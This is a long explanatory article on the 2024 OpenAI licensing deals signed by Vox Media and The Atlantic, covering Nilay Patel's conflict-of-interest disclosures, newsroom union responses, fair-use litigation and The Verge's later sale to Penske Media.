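# Nilay Patel on media companies' licensing deals with OpenAI, including Vox Media's

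## What did Vox Media and The Atlantic agree with OpenAI in 2024?

Nilay Patel is the editor-in-chief of The Verge, an American technology news site that he co-founded in 2011. He hosts its interview podcast, Decoder, and co-hosts its weekly news podcast, The Vergecast. He practised copyright law before he became a journalist, and the reporters and editors he manages belong to a union. Vox Media employed him in 2024 and agreed in 2026 to sell The Verge to Penske Media, as Knapp reported in *Penske Acquires Remaining Vox Media Brands One Month After Murdoch* (2026).

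On 29 May 2024, Vox Media and The Atlantic each announced a licensing deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Such deals let an AI company use a publisher's articles in return for money, services or both. Patel took no part in Vox Media's deal, which covered The Verge's articles along with those of Vox, New York Magazine, Eater, SB Nation and the company's other titles. The news site Axios, which broke the story, reported in *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* that both were multiyear deals that let OpenAI train its models on the publishers' archives and use current articles in ChatGPT's answers.

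### Training rights and display rights

The first permission, training rights, lets an AI company use articles to train a model. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous quantity of writing, and software adjusts the numbers inside the model after each round to improve its predictions. The finished model consists of those numbers and has no library of articles to consult, although it can sometimes reproduce passages that appeared often in its training data. Someone who gets a good answer from the model usually can't tell which publications contributed to it, and neither can the publications.

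Display rights are permission to quote, summarise and link to articles in a chatbot's answers. When a user asks a question, the system searches for relevant articles and gives their text to the model along with the question, and the model uses them to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. For example, under a deal the Financial Times had signed a month earlier, ChatGPT would draw on the newspaper's stories in real time and present details from them as a summary or quote, with a link, according to Nieman Lab's *The Financial Times inks new licensing deal with OpenAI* (2024). A publisher can see its articles being displayed and count the visitors who click. Display also puts the publisher's traffic at risk more directly than training alone does, since a reader who is satisfied with the summary may never click.

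Vox Media granted OpenAI both display and training rights. In a press release republished as OpenAI's *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024), the company announced the display rights, under which ChatGPT and future products would "draw upon" its journalism, with brand attribution and referrals of readers. The release is vaguer about training rights, stating that OpenAI "will enhance its technology with Vox Media's archives" without using the word "train". The Atlantic's announcement, republished as OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024), covers the display of its articles, with attribution and a link to the full text, but doesn't mention training. Axios reported that part of the deal.

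Pam Wasserstein, then Vox Media's president, gave more detail about how ChatGPT would display the company's work in a memo to staff, which VentureBeat (2024) printed in full. OpenAI had to credit Vox Media's brands and link to its sites whenever ChatGPT displayed or referred to their work. The contract also limited how much of a summary ChatGPT could show, though Wasserstein did not give the limit. She wrote that OpenAI would compensate Vox Media for using its published work, and that this set an important precedent for the industry. She also restated the company's position that bots that scrape its sites to train AI models without permission break copyright law and its terms of use. OpenAI holds that such training is lawful, and the companies made the deal without either changing its position.

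In exchange, OpenAI provided technology that Vox Media planned to use in two existing products not closely related to reporting. One was the Strategist Gift Scout, a search tool that matches shoppers with presents recommended by the Strategist, New York Magazine's shopping site. This is affiliate commerce, in which a publisher earns a commission when readers buy what it recommends. The other was Forte, an advertising platform launched in 2019 that uses first-party data, which the company collects about its own audience. OpenAI's tools would help Forte's advertisers refine their ads and choose whom to show them to.

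The Atlantic's product team also got privileged access to OpenAI's technology for an experimental site called Atlantic Labs. It would give feedback in return and have some say in how OpenAI presented news in future products.

### What the companies did not disclose

Neither publisher announced the price of its deal, or its length beyond the "multi-year" reported by Axios. Patel's own newsroom, The Verge, asked about the terms for its report *Vox Media and The Atlantic sign content deals with OpenAI*, but Vox Media spokesperson Lauren Starke declined to share them, as did Anna Bross for The Atlantic. Starke said only that Vox Media would begin sharing content with OpenAI in the coming weeks. Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive, described some of his company's terms to Patel that July.

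Other undisclosed terms matter nearly as much as the price. Nobody stated how much of Vox Media's compensation was cash and how much was access to OpenAI's products. The announcements and Wasserstein's memo also leave open what happens when a contract ends. OpenAI can immediately stop displaying a publisher's articles, but a model already trained on the publisher's archive would still exist, and the public documents don't indicate whether OpenAI may keep using it.

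### The deals with other publishers

OpenAI had been signing such contracts for almost a year before Vox Media and The Atlantic joined. The Associated Press signed first, in July 2023. Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico and Business Insider, followed in December, and then the French newspaper Le Monde and Spain's Prisa Media. The Financial Times became the fifth in April 2024, by the Columbia Journalism Review's count. Dotdash Meredith, the publisher of People and Investopedia, signed in May, and Rupert Murdoch's News Corp signed a week before Vox Media and The Atlantic announced their deals on 29 May.

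The publicly reported sums vary considerably in reliability. The largest is News Corp's, at about $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that figure, and The Japan Times (2024) noted that it includes credits for OpenAI's technology, so the yearly cash payment must have been lower than $50 million. The Verge reported $5 million to $10 million for the Financial Times without stating whether that was per year or for the whole contract. City AM's *Financial Times announced as latest publication to ink deal with OpenAI* describes the value as confidential and adds that OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations up to $5 million a year. The Decoder's *Vox Media and The Atlantic sign licensing agreements with OpenAI* puts Axel Springer's deal at tens of millions a year, also based on rumour.

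The most reliable payment figure is for Dotdash Meredith, because its parent company, IAC, had to publish accounts. OpenAI was paying Dotdash Meredith around $16 million a year, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) calculated was roughly 1% of the publisher's expected 2024 revenue of more than $1.5 billion. The money was nearly all profit, since the articles already existed.

The Verge observed that prices seemed to rise with the number of publications in a deal. If so, Vox Media, with more than a dozen brands, would have earned more than The Atlantic, with one. This is a guess that can't be checked against any published figures.

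### Fair use and the alternative of suing

Whether publishers had anything to sell OpenAI depended partly on whether its copying was fair use, a legal question that was open in 2024 and still is. Fair use in US copyright law permits some copying without the owner's permission, and a judge decides each case by weighing four factors. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is "transformative", meaning that the copier makes something new with a different purpose. The second is the nature of the original, with factual writing getting less protection than fiction. The third is how much of the work the copier took. The fourth is the effect of the copying on the market for the original, and licensing deals can be evidence on this factor. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers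 that license their work, arguing that OpenAI's and Microsoft's own conduct proves that "the content has a market price".

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 over the copying of millions of articles, and the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and others later brought similar claims. In its report on the Vox Media and Atlantic deals, Axios wrote that a publisher that sued instead of signing gave up early access to OpenAI's tools and faster money, perhaps as much as a settlement would bring, for the chance of a much larger award. The Times was claiming billions in statutory damages, which a court can grant for each registered work without proof of the actual loss. It had already spent $1 million on the case by late May 2024.

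More than two years later, the court had still not ruled on fair use, as Rijo reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). Both sides had asked the judge, Sidney Stein, to decide without a full trial. In their brief of 23 October 2026, the news publishers treat training and retrieval as separate uses and argue that neither is fair, according to PayAuthors' summary, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked permission to file a brief arguing that training the models was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If the court took Wikimedia's view, publishers could still charge for display, but an American AI company would have little reason to pay for training rights.

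A lawsuit can also end in a deal. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, counted around a dozen claims against OpenAI since the end of 2023 and reported that the Brazilian newspaper Folha had settled its claim by signing a commercial agreement with the company.

### How staff learned of the deals

Wasserstein sent Vox Media's employees a Slack message and an email moments before Axios published its story, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in RightsTech's *‘What’s in it for us?’ journalists ask as publications sign content deals*. The Vox Media Union, which represents the staff Patel manages at The Verge, complained in a statement quoted by Slashdot that its members had been "informed without warning". The union also warned that the partnership could harm its members and raised ethical and environmental objections to generative AI.

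New York Magazine's journalists have a separate union. It had given Vox Media a proposal on AI standards in March 2024, at the start of contract talks, and had spent more than two months asking for a reply. In *New York Magazine Union Demands Transparency on Vox Media’s OpenAI Partnership* (NewsGuild of New York, 2024), the union objected that management had signed with OpenAI while avoiding discussion of AI standards at the bargaining table. It promised to demand details of the deal as the talks went on.

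Staff at The Atlantic learned of the deal largely from outside coverage, and when they asked about the terms, management and OpenAI referred them to that same coverage, according to the union's statement, *The Atlantic Union alarmed, demands answers after licensing, product deal with OpenAI* (NewsGuild of New York, 2024). The union wanted the terms released to staff at once, followed by an all-hands meeting. It also quoted an article The Atlantic had run a week earlier on publishers' past partnerships with technology companies: "it never, ever works as planned."

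Much of the unions' concern was about jobs, but Axios (2024) reported in June that the agreements publishers had signed so far were mostly licences and set out no changes to newsroom structure or staffing. The unions feared what management might do next with the tools it now had on favourable terms.

The argument at The Atlantic continued through the summer. On 1 August, nearly 60 journalists sent a letter to Thompson and the editor-in-chief, Jeffrey Goldberg, asking for a serious offer on AI in their first union contract. In *We must have a voice in how AI affects our work* (2024), its announcement of the letter, the NewsGuild of New York complained that Thompson talked openly to reporters about the deal while he and other executives refused to give staff full details. The signatories also criticised ChatGPT's attribution and links, the part of the deal The Atlantic had advertised most.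 They had noticed ChatGPT producing gibberish web addresses instead of links to their work, and sending readers to sites that had summarised Atlantic stories rather than to the originals.

Bross replied for the company that its leaders agreed "with the general principles" of the letter. They had offered to commit not to publish AI-made content without human review, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *Journalists at 'The Atlantic' Demand Assurances Their Jobs Will Be Protected*. The bargaining committee answered that the company had "flatly refused" to promise not to replace employees with AI. Bross's reply, as the Post reported it, dealt with AI in the newsroom and did not change the terms of the OpenAI contract.

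The unions did win something in the contracts that followed:

- At The Atlantic, a tentative agreement gave editorial staff oversight of any AI used for editorial work, and four extra weeks of severance for AI-related layoffs, according to the NewsGuild.
- New York Magazine's union reached a tentative deal in February 2025 that barred layoffs due solely to AI, as set out in NewsGuild of New York's *Unionized New York Magazine staff reach contract deal with magazine, Vox Media* (2025).
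- The Vox Media Union's 250-member unit, The Verge's journalists among them, unanimously ratified a contract in June 2025. WGA East (2025), the union's parent body, listed a similar bar on layoffs, public disclosure of AI-generated material, and the right of employees to refuse a credit on work made with AI.

The highlights that the unions published from these three contracts include no share of the licensing money for the journalists who wrote the archives.

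## Can The Verge cover OpenAI independently when its owner has a deal with it?

The Verge kept publishing critical reporting about OpenAI after the deal, and there is no public evidence that Vox Media's executives interfered with it. Subtler effects, such as a reporter choosing a less awkward story, are harder to rule out. Patel has described feeling similar pressure himself in a different setting.

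### What Patel said in 2024

When Vox Media announced the deal, Patel wrote on the social network Threads that he had little to say, that the newsroom was independent of the company's business dealings, and that disclosure language would follow.

The hosts of The Vergecast discussed the deals on air on 31 May, two days after the announcement. In the notes for that episode, *Inside the Google algorithm*, the show's staff called disclosure "The Verge's brand" and asked listeners to email or phone with their views on how the hosts should talk about the subject. They also asked whether media companies were repeating the mistakes they had made with Facebook or trying to avoid them.

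Patel, the editor responsible for The Verge's reporting on OpenAI, said more on 11 July in the introduction to his Decoder interview with Thompson, which The Verge published as *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI*. He told listeners that Vox Media also had a deal with OpenAI, announced six weeks earlier on the same day as The Atlantic's. He said he didn't know very much about its terms because he worked on the editorial side, which a "strict firewall" separated from the business side. He suspected that all of these deals were pretty similar.

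### What a firewall and a disclosure protect against

The Verge's *Ethics Statement* promises a "strict wall" between its editorial team and its parent company's advertising teams. If the wall holds, an executive can't tell an editor to drop a story about a business partner, and a salesperson can't offer the partner friendly coverage. Patel also didn't know the deal's terms, which gave some protection because an editor who doesn't know when a contract comes up for renewal can't hold a damaging story until afterwards. But it meant he couldn't tell his audience how large the conflict was, only that one existed.

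A disclosure lets readers judge a story with the financial tie in mind. It also puts some pressure on the newsroom, since soft coverage looks worse next to a notice of the owner's deal.

Neither measure prevents self-censorship. Everyone at The Verge knows that OpenAI pays their employer, and a reporter worried about layoffs could prefer an easier story without a call from an executive. The measures also don't reduce a company's dependence on the money. If licensing income pays for journalists, losing it would hurt the newsroom even if its journalists knew little about the contract.

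How much The Verge itself depends on OpenAI's payments is not public. Helen Havlak, the publisher, who runs The Verge's business side, said in *Vergecast, 2026 edition* (2026) that most of its money came from advertising and a growing part from subscriptions. She didn't mention licensing, which suggests the deal mattered more to Vox Media as a whole than to The Verge's own budget, although she may have left it out.

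### How The Verge discloses the deal

The Verge's ethics statement doesn't fit the OpenAI deal well. The site promises to remind audiences of its relationship with major investors when it writes directly about their business, but the announced deal made OpenAI a customer and supplier of Vox Media, not an investor. The version of the statement online in April 2025 also required a disclosure on content that Vox Media produced with a partner, which doesn't describe ordinary reporting about OpenAI. That requirement was in a section on partnerships, which was missing from the version online in December 2025. Neither version mentions OpenAI or licensing deals, so a reader who consults the policy won't learn about the conflict or find standard wording for disclosing it.

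The Verge makes its disclosures within its stories and episodes. Its news report on the two deals identified Vox Media as its parent company. Patel's spoken disclosure on Decoder was fuller. He named his employer, described his own position and admitted how little he knew.

Disclosure can depend heavily on the hosts' judgment, as an exchange about Google shows. On the Vergecast of 21 April 2026, after Havlak had discussed Google's advertising business, Patel interrupted to disclose that Vox Media was suing Google over its monopoly in advertising technology. He said that he never thought about the lawsuit, and that this might be the first time they had needed to mention it on the show. "Disclosure is our brand," he said. The Vergecast discusses Google often, so he evidently thought the hosts needed to disclose the lawsuit only when they talked about advertising technology. If they treated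 OpenAI the same way, a listener could hear many conversations about ChatGPT without a reminder of the licensing deal.

### The advertisements Patel won't read

In the same episode, a listener asked why The Verge was trying so many new ways to make money. Patel answered that the site refused some ways of making money. "I won't read the ads," he said, for example, meaning host-read advertisements, in which a podcast's presenter recommends a product. Advertisers like them because listeners trust the presenter, which is also why Patel objects to them. He said his refusal drove the company's business side crazy.

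The Verge's substitute is the Hype Desk, a commercial team that includes former journalists. Its members try an advertiser's product and present it on the show so that Patel and his co-host David Pierce don't have to. By December 2025, The Verge had added the Hype Desk to its ethics statement and promised that the team worked entirely independently of the newsroom.

Patel's refusal to read advertisements is better evidence of his commitment than a written policy, because it means giving up money. But he could make that choice himself, whereas he had no choice about the OpenAI deal. His refusal therefore can't show how a newsroom behaves when its owner has already taken the money.

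### The critics

The bluntest attack came from Aftermath, a site about video games and internet culture, on the day of the announcement. *Media Companies Like Vox Are Feeding Their Journalists’ Work Into An AI* argued that readers couldn't trust The Verge to report critically on AI now that OpenAI was paying its owner. The writer granted that people he knew there did great work, but said that whatever a reporter wrote, readers would imagine Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, standing behind them "with a big novelty cheque". He argued that ethics and the appearance of ethics are often the same thing.

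Neither Patel's assurances of independence nor good stories answer Aftermath's argument, because Aftermath wasn't accusing anyone of writing soft stories. A better reply is that, by the same argument, readers shouldn't trust most of the technology press. The Vergecast episode in which Patel refused to read advertisements also carried advertisements for LinkedIn and Grammarly, both technology companies of the sort The Verge covers. If payment from the subject of a story to the reporter's employer is enough to destroy trust, readers shouldn't have trusted The Verge before the OpenAI deal. Still, the deal is worse than an advertisement in some respects. Anyone can see an advertisement, but the price of the licence is secret, and the contract tied Vox Media to a single company for years.

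Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor and media critic, argued that OpenAI was buying friendship. This is plausible if he meant the friendship of publishers' executives. Vox Media got money and technology from OpenAI, and had less reason to sue it. The Verge similarly reported that the deals appeared to protect OpenAI against copyright lawsuits. OpenAI could benefit from friendly executives even if every reporter at The Verge stayed hostile.

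Others complained that The Verge's leaders, who are usually outspoken about the technology industry, were quiet about this deal. That was fair about Patel's first statement, but less so after the Vergecast discussion two days later. It was weaker still after the July interview, in which he told Thompson that three unions, including the one representing his own team, were angry about the deals. Patel had good reason not to discuss the price, since he didn't know the terms, but he still debated whether publishers should sign at all. However, Thompson, the executive he questioned at length, had signed The Atlantic's contract. Vox Media's chief executive, Jim Bankoff, came up in the conversation but wasn't there to answer for Vox Media's deal.

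### The Pentagon story

The Verge's reporting on OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of Defense is a good example of critical coverage. In late February 2026, the government moved to blacklist Anthropic, a rival AI company that had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Altman then announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and implied that it kept the same limits.

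In *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance*, Hayden Field cited a source familiar with the negotiations who said that the Pentagon hadn't given way and that OpenAI had accepted "any lawful use" of its technology. Field noted that OpenAI had promised in the published terms to follow existing surveillance law, but that US intelligence agencies had run mass surveillance programmes they considered legal under the same laws. She also noted that the clause on autonomous weapons applied only where law or policy already required human control. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the agreement allowed bulk analysis of Americans' data, and Field printed the denial alongside a former OpenAI employee's criticism of its wording.

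It would be hard to describe this as the work of a newsroom that OpenAI had bought. But it is only partial evidence of independence, because the story was safe to write and a gentle article from The Verge would have stood out. Experts and people in the industry were already attacking the agreement in public. By 3 March Altman himself was calling it "opportunistic and sloppy" and renegotiating it, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) in Fortune.

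Vox Media had no obvious stake in OpenAI's military contracts, so any bias would more likely appear in coverage of subjects where it had a direct stake: whether AI companies should pay for articles, how well ChatGPT credits publishers and whether training on unlicensed work is legal. Readers also can't tell from a published story what an editor cut from it, or which other stories nobody pitched. A more convincing test would compare The Verge's coverage of those three subjects before and after May 2024 with that of similar publications whose owners had no deal.

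### Patel and Ben Smith on conflicts of interest

Patel returned to these problems in a 2026 Decoder interview, The Verge's *It’s about ethics in journalism, with Ben Smith*. Smith is the editor-in-chief of the news company Semafor, which gets about half its revenue from events. Semafor had put the heads of companies it covers on an advisory board for a new conference on Silicon Valley. Patel named Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella and asked how challenging journalism could work under that arrangement. Smith replied that Bloomberg also had an advisory board, that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal had similar bodies under other names, and that Semafor's reporters worked independently of its board.

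Patel then described the Code Conference, a technology event he had worked on. He used to wonder what would happen if The Verge published a damaging investigation of a chief executive the day before they were due on stage. The executive would probably cancel, and many people had bought tickets to see them. "It was just always in my mind," he said, although it never happened. He had wondered whether he should be causing the problem more often, and Smith joked that perhaps he hadn't published enough exposés.

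Critics of the OpenAI deal have a similar worry. Patel didn't say that he had softened or delayed anything, and no executive had asked him to. But he knew that tough reporting had a commercial cost, and the lack of a clash could mean either that the pressure had no effect or that it had worked. He could also notice such pressure more easily at the conference, where he dealt with the guests himself, than under a licensing contract whose terms he didn't know.

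Smith was more relaxed about several of the practices Patel dislikes. He pointed out that radio and television presenters used to read advertisements routinely, and said he had seen no evidence that this made them more corrupt. He also said disclosure had backfired in the US Congress, whose members must publish their stock trades. Websites now highlight the politicians whose trades did well. He said that research has not found widespread insider trading in Congress, but that the disclosures have convinced the public it is common. If he is right, telling readers about a deal with OpenAI could increase their suspicion as easily as reduce it.

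Patel agreed that audiences start by assuming everything is corrupt, so he makes independence part of what The Verge sells: "We are selling you this policy that we can't be bought." He recalled that the site used to disclose constantly that the cable company Comcast was an investor in Vox Media, even though Comcast didn't like him. He also noted that OpenAI now owned TBPN, a technology talk show that covers it. He didn't mention Vox Media's own deal with OpenAI, which was surprising in a conversation about this kind of conflict. The Verge was changing owners that year, though, and he may have thought the disclosure no longer applied.

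### The break-up of Vox Media

On 20 May 2026, Vox Media announced that it was selling New York Magazine, the Vox website and podcasts such as Pivot to Lupa Systems, the investment firm of James Murdoch, Rupert Murdoch's son. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the price at more than $300 million, citing people familiar with the sale. According to Fortune (2026), the business Murdoch bought kept the Vox Media name, and Bankoff, who was chief executive when the company signed with OpenAI, stayed to run it.

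The Verge was not part of the sale. It went with Eater, SB Nation and other titles into a group known as RemainCo, under the executive Ryan Pauley, according to The Hollywood Reporter's coverage as recounted in Roush (2026), *The Verge is sold to Penske Media*. Meanwhile, Patel was looking for a buyer himself and had spent the week meeting investors in search of a good steward for the site, according to a report by the media journalist Oliver Darcy cited in Roush (2026), *The Verge’s Patel is seeking a buyer*.

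If Darcy's report is correct, Patel was less strictly separated from the business side in 2026 than he had described in 2024. His involvement can reasonably be defended, since the choice of owner may affect a newsroom's independence more than any single contract. But investors interested in a technology publication may well have money in companies it covers, and Darcy couldn't establish whom Patel had met.

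Penske Media, which publishes Variety, Rolling Stone and Billboard, announced on 18 June that it had agreed to buy The Verge and most of Vox Media's remaining titles. Penske said it was already Vox Media's largest shareholder. The other shareholders were to keep a minority stake in the combined publishing group.

The break-up put the assets covered by the OpenAI deal under different owners. Penske got The Verge's articles and Forte, the advertising platform that OpenAI's technology was supposed to improve. Murdoch got New York Magazine, whose shopping site runs the Gift Scout, the other product OpenAI was helping with. Neither the buyers nor OpenAI has said which company took over the contract, or whether they divided it, and Penske's announcement doesn't mention OpenAI. The contract may have expired. The Atlantic's lasted two years, and if Patel was right that the deals were similar, Vox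 Media's would have ended around the time of the Murdoch sale.

Patel and Pierce discussed the sale and what would change for The Verge at the start of the 22 May Vergecast, The Verge's *The post-search Google era begins* (2026), and invited listeners to send questions. This was almost a month before Penske's announcement. The Verge has not announced any change to its OpenAI disclosure since then, so readers can't tell whether its owner still has a financial tie to OpenAI.

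The Verge has a new conflict of interest because its owner, Penske, sued Google over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results, blaming them for lost traffic and revenue. Tobitt (2026), in *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google*, reported on 1 October that a US judge had dismissed the case. Readers could suspect The Verge of being too harsh on Google because of the lawsuit, whereas the suspicion with OpenAI was that it might be too kind to a company that paid its owner.

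## What did The Atlantic's chief executive tell Patel the deal was for, and has his case held up?

Nicholas Thompson told Patel that the deal would bring The Atlantic revenue, a possible source of readers, help building products and some influence over how AI develops. As he predicted, AI companies have since signed deals with many more publishers. But there is little sign that chatbots will send publishers many readers, and the judge in The New York Times's lawsuit has yet to rule on the legal argument Thompson made.

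Thompson edited the technology magazine Wired before he became chief executive of The Atlantic, which Laurene Powell Jobs owns. He said he had talked to all the companies that make large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and had decided which terms he would accept.

### The four parts of the deal

In The Verge's transcript of the July 2024 interview, *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI*, Thompson gave more detail than either company's announcement:

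- OpenAI got training rights for two years. The Atlantic kept some control over what OpenAI's products could show their users.
- The Atlantic got credits to spend on OpenAI's technology. Its first product was a browser extension that showed people reading other sites related stories from The Atlantic.
- OpenAI could include The Atlantic in a search product that it had promised but not yet launched.
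- The two companies had a channel for fixing problems. When The Atlantic noticed something odd about ChatGPT's links to news sites, it told OpenAI, and "those things get fixed".

The last part was working less well than Thompson implied. Three weeks later, The Atlantic's journalists complained in their letter to him that ChatGPT was still inventing web addresses for their stories.

Thompson wouldn't disclose the price. He said the deal was material to The Atlantic's revenue in 2024 and 2025, and that nobody should assume it would continue in 2026.

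He also had a rule for keeping such deals away from the journalism, which he explained by comparing a publisher to a river. Editors work upstream, choosing and writing the stories they want, while the business side works downstream, fighting for traffic from Google, Facebook and anyone else. He thought publishers in the Facebook era had wrongly assumed that the platforms' payments would last and, much worse, had let the deals move upstream by assigning or editing stories to do well on Facebook. He said The Atlantic would publish exactly the same stories in 2024 and 2025 as it would have without OpenAI's money.

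Thompson could promise only that he wouldn't interfere himself. Later in the interview he said he didn't talk to the editors and didn't know what the magazine was running that day. This is how a firewall should work, but it also means he was poorly placed to notice if the deal affected an editor's choices.

### Money, leverage and traffic

Patel compared the deal to the news programmes that Facebook and Google paid for and then dropped after publishers came to depend on them. Thompson largely agreed, saying that technology companies look after their own interests and that their deals end. Expecting the deal to end was a sensible way to budget, but two years of income wouldn't make up for a permanent loss of readers. The deal therefore also had to bring The Atlantic traffic or a stronger bargaining position.

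Patel then asked what the payment was for. He suggested it might be compensation for articles OpenAI had already scraped, which would resemble settling a lawsuit The Atlantic hadn't filed. Or The Atlantic might be backing a challenger to Google and accepting a lower price in the hope of a larger reward later. Thompson rejected the idea that OpenAI was "paying for a sin". He had roughly estimated how much value journalism had added to OpenAI and what share The Atlantic deserved, though he admitted that the estimate depended heavily on his assumptions. He had also compared the cost of suing OpenAI with the likely proceeds and decided not to sue.

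Thompson thought the deal might help in negotiations with Google, though Google had much more power over publishers because they couldn't fully block it. He guessed that Google was waiting for the result of The Times's lawsuit, and that it feared paying for AI answers would lead publishers to demand money for 25 years of search links. Google announced its first AI deals with publishers in December 2025. Tobitt noted that these deals built on existing commercial partnerships and didn't mention licensing. Google was therefore paying some publishers without accepting that it owed them for using their articles, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI's contracts led it to do so.

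The contract didn't guarantee any traffic. Thompson said ChatGPT was already sending some, and that each visitor might see an advertisement or eventually subscribe. Asked whether OpenAI's search product could become a reliable source of readers, he answered, "That's the bet." He was sure AI products wouldn't match Google's search traffic within three years, and hoped only that they would send some.

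Evidence that has emerged since then makes even this modest bet look doubtful:

- Microsoft recorded click-through rates 83% to 93% lower from its Copilot chatbot than from its Bing search engine for The New York Times's and Daily News's sites, as Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, reported from unsealed court filings.
- The same filings quote Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, describing its products as "largely substitutive" for publishers' work.
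- OpenAI collected about 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent to a website in June 2025, compared with 18 for Google. These figures come from the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and appear in PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

OpenAI disputes that it has reduced publishers' readership. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) cites Avi Goldfarb, an economist OpenAI's lawyers hired, who analysed individual users' browsing and found that people who took up ChatGPT didn't visit the suing publishers' sites any less. Even if he is right, his finding doesn't show that ChatGPT brings publishers the new readers Thompson hoped for. None of these figures cover The Atlantic, whose contract may have secured it better links than other publishers get.

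### What happened when the two years ended

Patel raised the common criticism that OpenAI would train on the articles for two years, stop paying, and keep the improved model forever. Thompson replied that, under the contract, OpenAI could use The Atlantic's articles in any model it built during the two years, but would then destroy its copy. He said OpenAI trained each new model on entirely new data, so "when it gets to GPT6 they won't" have The Atlantic's work without another deal. He expected this to strengthen his position in the next negotiation.

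This answered only part of the criticism. Thompson didn't say OpenAI would have to withdraw models it had already trained, so OpenAI could presumably keep earning money from them. The articles could also influence later models indirectly, if OpenAI trained those on text generated by the earlier ones. Thompson touched on this when he said that such synthetic data may derive from human writing.

The two years ended around May 2026, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models. No one has publicly announced whether The Atlantic renewed the deal or let it lapse. OpenAI still renews some contracts. Future (2026), a publisher of specialist magazines and websites, announced on 3 December that its content would continue to appear in ChatGPT. The Atlantic may have renewed without announcing it, or may have let OpenAI continue only to display its articles.

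Even if the deal lapsed, GPT-6 could still contain The Atlantic's work. The limit Thompson described depended on when OpenAI built a model, and he guessed GPT-6 would be the first built outside the two years. If OpenAI did the main training before the contract ended, the licence could have covered it.

OpenAI may also have other copies of the articles. It told the court in The Times's case that it had trained models on a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, and that training on publicly available pages is fair use. If The Atlantic's contract banned any further training on its articles, OpenAI would break it by training on these copies. But if the contract only gave permission for two years, OpenAI could argue that it never needed permission. Thompson's description suggests a ban, but only the contract's wording could settle this.

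Readers can't find out by questioning ChatGPT, because models rarely repeat articles word for word. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million conversations for the suing publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim passages. The publishers had to get evidence through the court. OpenAI says the publishers' experts identified only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million articles in the case as training material.

Thompson may also have had less to sell in 2026 than he expected. *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026) reports Rob Kelly's finding that training rights were becoming less common in the 99 deals he has logged. An AI company that mainly wants current articles for its answers has less reason to pay for a magazine's archive.

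### The coin flip and the fourth factor

Patel mostly asked questions or challenged Thompson in the interview, but he gave his own opinion on copyright. He called the outcome of the lawsuits a "total coin flip" and stuck to 50/50 when Thompson suggested other odds. He thought a judge's feelings could decide it. A judge might favour the AI companies just after using an image generator to make a storybook for a grandchild, but not just after hearing AI imitations of "Johnny B. Goode".

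Thompson said that if The Times won, every publisher would get much more money from AI companies, and if it lost, they would all get much less. At even odds, a two-year licence was a reasonable hedge, because The Atlantic would be paid whatever happened and could ask for more later if The Times won. Patel asked whether Thompson was just waiting for the lawsuits to finish. If so, two years wasn't long enough, because the contract ended before the court had ruled.

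Thompson then argued that the deals would help The Times win its case, because they showed that a market existed for articles as AI training material. Patel connected this to the fourth factor of the fair use test, which concerns market harm. He restated Thompson's point, that publishers need a market with prices before they can show harm to it, but didn't say whether he thought the argument would work. "And we are setting the market," Thompson replied. When Patel pressed him, he said the case would depend on a thousand more important things.

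The argument is that if The Atlantic can sell OpenAI the right to train on its articles, The Times could too. OpenAI copied The Times's articles without buying that right, and The Times lost the fee. If every AI company did this, nobody would pay for training rights, so the copying harms a market The Times could have profited from.

The main objection is that this argument is circular. A company whose copying is fair use doesn't owe a fee, so The Times lost a fee only if OpenAI needed a licence, which is the question the court must decide. In a brief against book authors in the same litigation, OpenAI (2026) relied on *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley*, a 2006 ruling by the federal appeals court that covers New York. That court considers lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". It also held that copyright owners can't prevent a transformative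 use just by starting to sell licences for it.

Deals like The Atlantic's are good evidence that a market for training rights is developing. They don't help with the second part of the ruling, because a judge who finds training transformative can disregard the lost fees however many contracts exist. Publishers can cite an older case from the same appeals court, *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which the court counted lost photocopying fees against the oil company partly because a clearing house already sold the licences. But the court had found that Texaco's copying wasn't transformative.

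In a footnote to the brief, OpenAI's lawyers predicted that the authors would cite the company's commercial partnerships as proof of a market, and said this wouldn't change their own analysis. They also argued that negotiating for the rights to individual books would cost more than the books were worth for training a model. That would be harder to argue about news publishers, since OpenAI has licensed whole archives with a single contract.

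The contracts are also weak evidence of what training rights are worth. The Atlantic sold training and display rights together, partly in exchange for credits, at an undisclosed price. OpenAI may also have been paying to avoid a lawsuit. The US government, which supports OpenAI in the case, pointed out in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) that publishers can sell access to paywalled or real-time material even if training is fair use. On that view, publishers could have made some of these deals without any legal right to charge for training.

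### How the courts and the Copyright Office have treated lost licence fees

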